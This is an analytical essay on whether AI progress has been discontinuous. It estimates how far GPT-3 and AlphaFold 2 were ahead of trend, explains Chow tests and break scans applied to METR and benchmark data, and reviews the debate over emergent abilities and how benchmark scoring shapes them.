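During the 2021 debate, a commenter who had plotted past scores judged that GPT-3 was a discontinuity "but not a very shocking one", estimating that ordinary progress would have taken one or two more years to reach its score. By the formula, that estimate implies that perplexity had been falling by 16% to 22% a year. GPT-3 would reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold only if perplexity had been falling by less than 5% a year. The commenter's graph would therefore have to be very wrong for GPT-3 to count as a substantial discontinuity on this measure.

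Parameter count gives an even smaller figure, putting GPT-3 roughly half a year ahead of trend. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had appeared only four months earlier, and a commenter on Sempere's prior thought this might break the exponential trend. But the record had already risen fiftyfold, from 340 million to 17 billion, between BERT in late 2018 and Turing-NLG in February 2020. At that rate, another tenfold rise would take about nine and a half months.

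Gwern thought the whole exercise was irrelevant. He replied to the commenter with the graph that GPT-3's impact had "nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank". He objected, as he had in his essay, that a smooth curve does not show which abilities a model will have. He said scores on the tasks people care about were "all wildly jumpy", and he suspected that perplexity looks smooth because it averages over hundreds or thousands of separate breakthroughs and plateaus.

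The commenter replied that his claim was only about predictability. He said a competent observer who extended the charts in 2018 would have expected a model with about GPT-3's measured scores, but perhaps two years later than GPT-3 arrived. He agreed that nobody he knew of had predicted its specific abilities. He also doubted that perplexity was as uninformative as Gwern supposed, and cited Google's tests of a chatbot, in which human judges rated how sensible and specific each reply was. Their ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. He conceded that arithmetic might be an exception.

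Another participant defended perplexity as a graded version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Both test whether a machine can produce the text a person would produce, but perplexity also works on models far too weak to fool anybody.

The chatbot result is the most useful of these replies because it is evidence about an actual task. But it covers only one task, and Gwern's point still stands for any ability that nobody has checked against perplexity. He did not, however, offer another measure with historical data. Without one, we can call the scores "wildly jumpy" but can't say how many years ahead GPT-3 was.

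The size of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also depends on the text used to measure it. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 8.6 to 3.0, or to 1.92 when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On a logarithmic scale, those gains are about 1.9 and 2.7 times the gain on Penn Treebank, a collection of older text. Earlier models may also have been improving faster on LAMBADA, so the larger gains do not show that GPT-3 was further ahead of trend there.

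### AlphaFold 2 and the protein contests

CASP gives a better test. Its organisers score each prediction from 0 to 100 on a scale called GDT, which measures how closely the predicted positions of a protein's parts match those found by experiment. A score of about 90 is comparable to the accuracy of laboratory methods. The hardest category, free modelling, covers proteins with no similar known structure to use as a template. Our World in Data's *Protein folding prediction accuracy* tracks the best team's median score in that category.

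According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, no system had scored much above 40 before 2018, DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 that year, and AlphaFold 2 reached 92.4 in 2020. The 92.4 figure covers proteins of all kinds, while the earlier ones appear to be for free modelling. *AlphaFold at CASP14* gives DeepMind's free-modelling median for 2020 as 87.0, which is the fairer comparison. The working figures are therefore 40 in 2016, 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

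If the trend includes the first AlphaFold, the score had been rising by 10 points a year. AlphaFold 2 gained 27 points in two years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 2.7 years, so AlphaFold 2 was about eight months ahead of trend.

That looks absurdly small because the first AlphaFold had itself been a surprise. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a protein researcher who competed in the 2018 contest, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that that version had improved on the previous best by about 1.8 times the recent average gain. If its improvement was 20 points, that average would be about 11 points per contest, or 5.6 a year, between 2012 and 2016. He wrote that the curve had been basically flat for roughly ten years before 2012. The table applies the straight-line formula to each possible past rate.

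| Period used for the past rate | Points per year | AlphaFold 2, measured from the 2018 score | Both AlphaFolds together, measured from the 2016 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 10 | 0.7 years ahead | – |
| 2012–2018 | 7 | 1.8 years ahead | – |
| 2012–2016 | 5.6 | 2.9 years ahead | 4.5 years ahead |
| 2002–2016 | 1.6 | 15 years ahead | 26 years ahead |

The scores are rounded, and AlQuraishi used means while the other figures are medians. He also warned that the difficulty of the proteins varies between contests and that his averages should be taken "with a mountainful of salt". Differences of a year between the rows therefore mean little, but the gap between the last row and the others is too wide for rounding to explain.

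The second row best fits AI Impacts' conventions. Its researchers normally start a new trend where a flat curve turns upward, and they use every result up to the new one. The last row breaks the first rule, but it may describe how the result felt to people who remembered the flat years. Extending that long record from 2016 would have put a score of 87 in the mid-2040s, which fits Ramakrishnan's remark that AlphaFold 2 had come decades early.

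Whether the first AlphaFold belongs to the earlier trend depends on what is being tested. A forecaster in early 2020 knew about it and should have included it. But if the test is whether DeepMind's arrival changed the field, both systems are part of the change and the earlier trend ends in 2016. AlQuraishi gave some reasons to see the first AlphaFold as continuous with earlier work. It extended methods that academic groups had been developing for about seven years, and the second-placed team in 2018 improved by almost exactly the usual amount. Two other groups had each found part of the improvement, and he thought the field might have combined them by 2020 without DeepMind. In 2018, he called the system "an anomalous leap", but two years later, with AlphaFold 2 for comparison, he wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that it had been "within the bounds of the usual expectations of academic progress",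 although at a faster rate.

The GDT scale is also a problem because it stops at 100, so a team at 87 cannot gain another 27 points, however good its next system is. AI Impacts' alternative scales for AlexNet can be used here too. The distance from a perfect score fell from 60 in 2016 to 40 in 2018 and 13 in 2020. With the first AlphaFold included in the trend, AlphaFold 2 was 0.7 years (eight months) ahead on the raw score, 3.5 years ahead on the logarithm of the distance, and 10.5 years ahead on one divided by the distance. The 10.5-year figure just passes the threshold for a substantial discontinuity, although it uses the same three contests and the same past period as the eight-month figure.

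One baseline has the advantage of having been chosen before the result. In 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued, with the first AlphaFold included, the average score might reach about 85 in four years, or by 2022. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. AlphaFold 2 passed that level in 2020, about two years ahead of the projection. This lead is the best single estimate available of the size of the jump, and it agrees with the second row of the table.

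### How far the choices decide the verdict

Perplexity and parameter count both put GPT-3 between half a year and two years ahead of trend. Even an implausibly slow estimate of past progress puts it less than ten years ahead. Supporting the claim that GPT-3 was a large discontinuity therefore requires a different kind of measure, such as the benchmark Gwern proposed.

The estimates above for AlphaFold 2 run from under one year to 26 years, so the verdict could go either way. They pass ten years only if we count the flat decade in the past rate or give very heavy weight to the last few points before a perfect score. Each choice is defensible, but a critic could reasonably reject either. Making both gives about 160 years, counted from the 2018 score, but this requires a past rate that AI Impacts' conventions would reject and a scale on which the last few points count for almost everything.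 It is therefore a weak reason to put AlphaFold 2 beside nuclear weapons or the first transatlantic telegraph. AlphaFold 2 was probably a few years early, on a measure that many research groups had been trying to improve. That is stronger evidence against Christiano than he allowed when he guessed that the problem had little value, but weaker than headlines about a "gargantuan leap" would suggest.

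The robust label is even harder to justify, because the rising part of the CASP record before AlphaFold 2 consists of only four contests. AlQuraishi thought the 2014 contest showed barely any improvement and the 2018 contest showed twice the usual improvement. With so few and such uneven results, a wide range of scores could plausibly have continued the trend.

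## Statistical tests for a change of trend

A test for a change of trend can detect a lasting rise in the rate of progress, which the number of years ahead of trend does not measure. Any such test compares the apparent change with how far scores normally stray from their trend, and four contests are too few to show that for CASP.

### One line against two

Suppose that a researcher has n models, each with a release date and a score. She fits one straight line to all of them, choosing the line that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Call that sum RSS₁. She then splits the models at some date, fits a separate line on each side, and adds up the squared misses again to get RSS₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so RSS₂ cannot exceed RSS₁. What matters is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory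 Chow, measures it with

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2] / [RSS₂ / (n − 4)].

The 2 is the number of extra values the second line needs, a starting level and a slope. The n − 4 is the number of scores left for estimating noise after fitting the four values that define both lines. If the trend did not change, F is usually around 1.

Here is an invented series of eight models, released at equal intervals.

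| Date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 20 |

A single line fitted to all eight models has a slope of 2.7 and a residual sum of squares of RSS₁ = 19.98. If we split the series after the fourth model and fit a line to each half, the slopes are 1.2 and 3.8. The squared residuals sum to 0.8 in the first half and 1.8 in the second, so RSS₂ = 2.6. Then F = ((19.98 − 2.6) / 2) / (2.6 / 4), or about 13.4.

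If the noise is independent and bell-shaped, and if the researcher picked the date before seeing the scores, the chance of getting an F at least this large without any break is

p = [1 + 2F / (n − 4)]^(−(n − 4)/2).

For F = 13.4 and n = 8, that is 1.7%, comfortably below the conventional 5%.

### Scanning for the date

Researchers seldom know the date of a change beforehand. They try every possible split, usually leaving at least three models on each side, and keep the one with the largest F. The invented series has three candidate splits.

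| Split after model | Slope before | Slope after | F | p, if the date was fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.6 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 8.2 | 3.8% |

The split after model 3 fits best, but the next split fits almost as well, so the date of the change is uncertain by at least one release. The p-value is also too low, because the researcher tried three splits and kept the one with the largest F. Multiplying it by three gives an upper limit of about 5%, so the series only just passes the test even though its slope more than tripled.

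Multiplying is crude, since neighbouring splits share most of their data. The usual remedy is to build the comparison by resampling:

1. Fit one line to the real series and collect the misses.
2. Make an artificial series by adding randomly drawn misses to that line. It has no break, by construction.
3. Run the whole scan on the artificial series and record its largest F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest F is at least as large as the real one.

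This gives chance the same freedom to choose a date that the researcher had.

### How a real break stays hidden

The number of models matters most. If the date of the change is fixed in advance, F must exceed 3.6 to be significant at the 5% level with 20 models, 6.9 with eight and 19 with six. With four models, the two lines fit every point exactly, so the noise cannot be estimated.

Noise can hide even a large change. If every point in the invented series lay twice as far from the same two underlying lines, F would drop from 13.4 to 3.3, and p would rise to 14%.

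A break in trend is also hard to detect on a saturated benchmark, where models already score close to the maximum. On a typical S-shaped scale, the same gain in ability that lifts one model from 50% to 73% lifts a later model only from 98.2% to 99.3%. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, the second gain amounts to fewer than two extra problems, so scores near the maximum would barely move even if progress doubled in speed.

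The choice of scale can also create a false break. A quantity that doubles every year curves upwards on an ordinary graph, so two lines fit it better than one, and a Chow test with enough data will show a speed-up in steady exponential growth. Researchers therefore usually take logarithms first, which assumes that exponential growth is the normal case.

### Jumps in level and changes in slope

A large F does not show what kind of change occurred, because the Chow test asks about two things at once. We can separate them by writing the trend as

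score = a + b·t + c·S + d·S·(t − τ),

where τ is the date of the break, and S is 0 before it and 1 from then on. A jump in level makes c positive, and a faster rate makes d positive. For the invented series with τ = 5, c is 2.3 with a standard error of 1.2, and d is 2.6 with a standard error of 0.5. With so few models an estimate has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to pass the 5% level. The change in slope passes easily and the jump does not.

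The natural test for a discontinuity is whether a single new score falls outside the range predicted from earlier scores. The first four scores predict 6.0 for date 5, with a 95% range from 1.7 to 10.3. The actual score of 8 is within that range, even though it belongs to the first model on the new trend. For date 6 the upper limit is 12.4, and the score of 13 just exceeds it. A scan that requires three models on each side of a break can also miss a recent change, because it cannot place a break at either of the two newest models, however far above the line they are.

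People were still arguing over this distinction in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had studied released and unreleased models at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the released models alone could also fit a one-time jump, with one model, Mythos, above the trend line and the rate of progress unchanged. He thought the unreleased models ruled that out. METR warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

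### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single one gives a long series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them together. The authors, from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, assumed that each model has one ability number C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is then

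score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models' scores link their tests. The researchers fitted all the abilities and difficulties together to 1,324 scores from 179 models, and fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it does not assume that progress is smooth.

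The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year from 2023. A single number cannot capture everything about a model, and Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Still, the authors found that the scale predicted METR's quite different measure fairly well.

Ho and colleagues simulated accelerations in AI ability to measure how soon they could be detected. Ability rose at a steady rate, then suddenly two, four or eight times as fast. Each simulated model had noisy scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers fitted two joined lines to the best models, estimated the date of the change as part of the fit, and counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise and an acceleration that affected every model, they detected a doubling of the rate within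 two to three months. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

That speed came with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If one period in five really contained an acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be genuine. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

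On the real scores, the method placed a break in April 2024. Ability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, a 1.95-fold increase that just misses the twofold criterion. The near miss matters little, since the criterion is a round number. The more serious weakness is that the paper gives no p-value for the historical break, only the false-alarm rate from simulations.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar 90% acceleration in April 2024, but it uses Epoch's own index, which is built with the same method and so adds little independent support. The page also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's data in October 2024. This is better evidence because METR times people on tasks instead of combining published benchmark scores, although many of the models are the same.

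### METR's doubling times

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks mostly involve software. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the resulting trends.

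| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The table does not test for a steady speed-up, though it appears to show one. Its three windows overlap because all of them include the models from 2024 onwards, and anyone who tries several starting dates and reports only the fastest rate has not corrected for the number of dates tried. The estimated rate also depends on the choice of tasks. The 95% interval for the rate since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days with the new tasks and from 129 to 211 days with the old. The new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend line although the models had not changed.

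METR corrected an error in its statistics two months later. It estimates each model's chance of success on a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The software had been penalising large values of β, which made the curves too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut removes about six weeks of progress, too little to overturn a multi-year trend but enough to matter for a break that rests on the last two or three models. By April 2026, with newer models added, METR's fitted doubling times were about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, according to the writer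 Dror Poleg.

Other reasonable choices have larger effects on the newest models. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but at just over 7 hours when it left out the publicly available tasks. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's results had improved, because the fitted curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling decisions.

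Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 131 days per doubling, that interval spans 16 months of progress. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show its limits, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated. The essay *How to game the METR plot* also counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading models of 2025 fell.

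These intervals probably make the trend look less certain than it is. METR calculates them separately for each model, but all the models face the same tasks. An unlucky selection of tasks would shift many of their horizons in the same direction, so the slope can be more certain than the individual horizons. This helps much more in detecting a change over several years than one that began two models ago. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate its precision.

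### An S-curve through the same points

Some readers of METR's data saw a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the 15 models that had set records. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster up to an inflection point, then levels off towards a ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

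The comparison favours the sigmoid, which has one more adjustable parameter. The error is also measured in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of minutes. Measuring in minutes lets a few recent models with long horizons determine the result, while GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds hardly affects it. The paper acknowledges that the two curves optimise different things, and says it aims to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

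A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's estimates for leading models in the spring and summer of 2025 were around 100 minutes on the old tasks, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is 300 minutes, so the simple sigmoid failed almost at once. Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for basic ability and one for the step-by-step reasoning that companies began to train into models in 2024. Its second inflection point falls in June 2026, so one high score in February does not refute it.

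The paper is right, though, that 15 data points can support very different forecasts. Having so few points also makes it hard to identify a past break in the trend, because a gradual curve and two straight lines that meet at a corner can fit a short series almost equally well.

### A scan that found a break

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the clearest use of the full procedure. It tests how well models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model under test proposes experiments on eight research problems, and a second, fixed model writes the code. The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach some score and the tested model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2.

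The scan covered 17 leading models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, and tested for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The search was then repeated on 3,000 artificial series, made by resampling the residuals from a single trend line. In the real data, the largest F statistic was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and fewer than one in a thousand artificial series produced one as large. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before that date and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

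The authors also redrew their tasks and runs 1,000 times and repeated the scan for a break date each time. The scan placed the break at 11 December in 48% of the draws and mostly at nearby releases in the rest, so it is more certain that a break occurred than when it occurred. Only six of the models came before GPT-5.2, so the estimate of the earlier rate is imprecise, with an interval from 6.6 to 54 months. The break remained under most changes to the method. It appeared least often, in 82% of draws, when the two newest models were left out.

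A second measure from the same runs, the performance multiplier, showed no significant break. It compares the quality of the final result with the expert's and ignores how quickly the model got there. Its largest F was 7.2, at the same date. The formula for a date fixed in advance gives a p-value of about 0.8%, but the resampled scan gave 12%, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Without the resampling, both measures would have appeared to show a break. The models therefore got faster at reaching a given standard, but the evidence that the standard itself began to rise faster is weak.

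### What these series contain about 2021

None of these studies set out to examine 2021, and their data barely reach it.

| Series | Models released before 2022 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, main fit | none | faster from April 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues, with older data | a handful at most | faster from mid-2024 |
| METR | two, GPT-2 and GPT-3 | shorter doubling times in later windows |
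| Ge and colleagues | the same two | slower from June 2025 |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | none | faster from December 2025 |

No reported break falls in 2020 or 2021, but most of these series could not have shown one then. A scan that needs three models on each side of a break could not place one in METR's data before March 2022, the date of the third model, GPT-3.5. Ho and colleagues left out the years before 2023 because so few models linked the benchmarks. When they put the older data back, the estimated acceleration in 2024 fell to about 1.7-fold, and they warned that the scores of early models were especially unreliable.

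A rough calculation from METR's old time-horizon estimates shows no sign of a surge in 2021. The course page *AI Doubling Rate* lists them as 2.4 seconds for GPT-2 (February 2019), 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 (May 2020), 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023). The horizon doubled every 248 days over the first gap, every 323 days over the second and every 115 days over the third. Growth was slowest over the second gap, which includes all of 2021. But each doubling time rests on only two models, and none of the listed models is from 2021.

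Records of training compute reach much further back, and Epoch AI's *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) divides them into eras. Before 2010, the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months. With the arrival of deep learning, it began to double about every six months. Around late 2015, companies started to train a separate class of large-scale models with 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary ones. GPT-3 belongs to that class. A companion study, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), finds that language models began to grow faster in 2018. Their parameter counts rose by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, then by five more in the next four years. Both studies therefore place the big changes in these inputs before GPT-3.

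The Batch listed seven models that successively held the record for parameter count, from BERT in October 2018 to Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. A Chow scan on the logarithm of parameter count can test only two splits if each side must have at least three models. F is 0.5 for the split just before Turing-NLG and 0.7 for the one just before GPT-3. It would have to exceed 9.6 for a significant break at a date fixed in advance. The record grew about 37-fold a year up to Turing-NLG and about 11-fold a year from GPT-3 on, so if growth changed at all, it slowed.

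The test found no break, but it can't rule one out. The 95% interval for the change in slope is so wide that the yearly growth factor could have risen more than twentyfold from GPT-3 onwards without the test detecting it. A study can support the claim that there was no break only if its interval excludes every change large enough to matter. No series here on the abilities of AI systems around 2021 comes close to meeting that standard.

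The missing data would be hard to recover. When METR moved to its new tasks, it did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because this would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A useful scan would need several models from before and after 2021, scored on tasks easy enough for GPT-2 to pass some and hard enough for 2022 models to fail some.

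## Whether steady progress can produce sudden abilities

Even with scores from every year, a benchmark could show a jump or a smooth rise depending on how its tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and only a completely correct answer earns a point. The model then earns the point with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
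|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of completing the task | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Raising p from 0.70 to 0.95 lifts the score from about 3% to about 60%. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.70, which is nearly as large an improvement, adds less than three percentage points. A small test can miss that early gain entirely. A model with p = 0.50 solves about one problem in a thousand, so on a test of 100 problems it has a 91% chance of scoring zero.

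If each step is a single token, the prediction error on it is −ln p, and the score is e^(−10 × error). As p rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the error falls sevenfold, from 0.36 to 0.05. By the formula Gwern used, a thousand times more compute cuts average prediction error by only 28%. If the error on this task also fell by 28%, the score would rise only from 3% to 8%. The smooth fall in average error therefore can't explain a sharp rise in the score by itself. The error on the tokens that matter to the task has to fall much faster than the average.

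### The dispute over scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as models grow, then rises sharply. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP of compute to train. Another example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

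Wei and colleagues saw that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual gains. On six emergent tasks, they found that prediction error on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where a model only has to choose an option.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They asked four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, performance on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must change, add or delete to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

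"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also re-examined classification tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump. The jumps disappeared when the multiple-choice grade was replaced with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer. The paper also showed that a change of scoring could create jumps. Image classifiers that got steadily better at recognising single handwritten digits seemed to leap ahead when they earned a point only for getting a whole set of digits right.

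The rescoring is convincing evidence about GPT-3's arithmetic because it changed only how the same outputs were scored. It is a weaker test of how smoothly the arithmetic improved, since there were only four model sizes and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the second largest. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Their best-known finding is that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. The remaining 8% were claimed under other metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) wrongly cites the finding as showing that 8% survived a change of metric.

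### What a finer measure leaves unexplained

Later experiments found some abrupt changes that do not depend on the choice of metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared each model's prediction error with its scores on 12 tests. Models with the same error scored about the same, whatever their size. Scores improved from the start on eight tests, but on the other four, including MMLU and a set of maths word problems, they stayed at chance until the error fell to about 2.2. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer. Beyond the threshold, however, scores climbed gradually, so the result is closer to a bend in the curve than a jump.

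Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random starting points for each network size, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs was growing. Researchers can seldom afford to train a large model more than once, so their charts may show a jump when only the odds of success changed.

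The same split appeared when Zhao and colleagues reset part of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on data that was 10% exam questions. The split remained when they measured prediction error on the answers. A version three times larger passed the same test consistently. The failing models had mainly not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. Nobody has retrained a model of GPT-3's size hundreds of times to see whether its abilities split this way.

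A jump can also happen within a single training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten runs for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of a run, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. The jump came at different points in different runs and, on average, earlier in larger models. Some small models never showed it. The models that improved had learned new attention patterns, which determine how much a network draws on each earlier token. When the researchers copied those patterns into the previous saved copy, its performance rose by most of the same amount. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the result, because probability is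 a continuous measure. However, the tasks were short and simple.

Many small jumps can add up to a smooth curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) breaks down the overall error of a model learning to add three-digit numbers. It reports that individual digit positions and carrying improved separately, at different times. This gives some support to Gwern's suspicion that perplexity looks smooth because it averages over many breakthroughs, although he was comparing finished models and the paper studies a model during training.

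### Predicting the rise from smaller models

An abrupt rise is less of a problem for a forecaster who can calculate where it will occur. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 of them, or 39%, improved predictably as prediction error fell. On some of the other 28, scores got worse in better models, went up and down, or showed no trend, so not all 28 were examples of emergent abilities. The same test could also look regular in one study and erratic in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

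Newer methods predict test scores more accurately. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tests. Its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for ordinary S-shaped curves. That average could be low even if the network made large errors on the few tests where scores jump.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, worked directly on tests where small models score near zero. They made the tests easier by showing a model part of the solution or by mixing in the predictions of a stronger model. Scores then rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra scale. In its simplest form, their curve is

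accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help and σ is the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues also used. The researchers fit the curve to small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero and C to the compute of the large model.

Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the score on maths word problems of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute, and came within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%. A standard curve missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when they added models with up to 10²² FLOP. The best forecast needed a stronger model as a teacher, which is a problem when predicting the strongest model yet, but simpler versions that used only worked solutions also beat the standard method. They tested the method on models that already existed. It also requires someone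 to have written the benchmark, so it would not have answered Gwern's complaint that nobody had named GPT-3's new abilities in advance.

### Size, training time and the calendar

Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes, and Baherwani and colleagues followed individual models through training. People who said that AI had jumped in 2021 were comparing AI at different dates. Progress can be abrupt in any one of these three comparisons without being abrupt in the others.

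A chart of scores against model size may not show change over time. Brown and colleagues described every size of GPT-3 in the same paper, so the 13-billion-parameter version that could do some arithmetic became public on the same day as the smaller ones that could not. A jump during training is also mostly invisible outside the laboratory, because users normally get only the finished model. The saved copies that Baherwani and colleagues compared were typically 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps, a gap of about 17 hours if the run lasted 100 days. Such a jump matters to a developer who tests an unfinished model once a month, but it does not affect the public record of progress.

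When an ability rises steeply but continuously with model size, it jumps in calendar time only if laboratories cross the steep part in one large increase in size. GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters (nearly seven doublings) as GPT-2, which came out 15 months earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of getting each step of the ten-step task right rose by the same amount with each doubling, from 0.70 to 0.95 over that range.

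| Doublings in size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3% | 5% | 7% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 41% | 60% |

Someone who saw only the first and last models would report a leap of 57 points. If a laboratory had released a model at every doubling, the largest rise from one model to the next would have been 19 points. At one doubling a year, the full rise would have taken seven years.

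Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, came out between GPT-2 and GPT-3 and would have scored about 15% in this example. Someone following the whole field would therefore have seen a smaller jump than someone following only OpenAI, but the last step would still have been from 15% to 60% in about four months.

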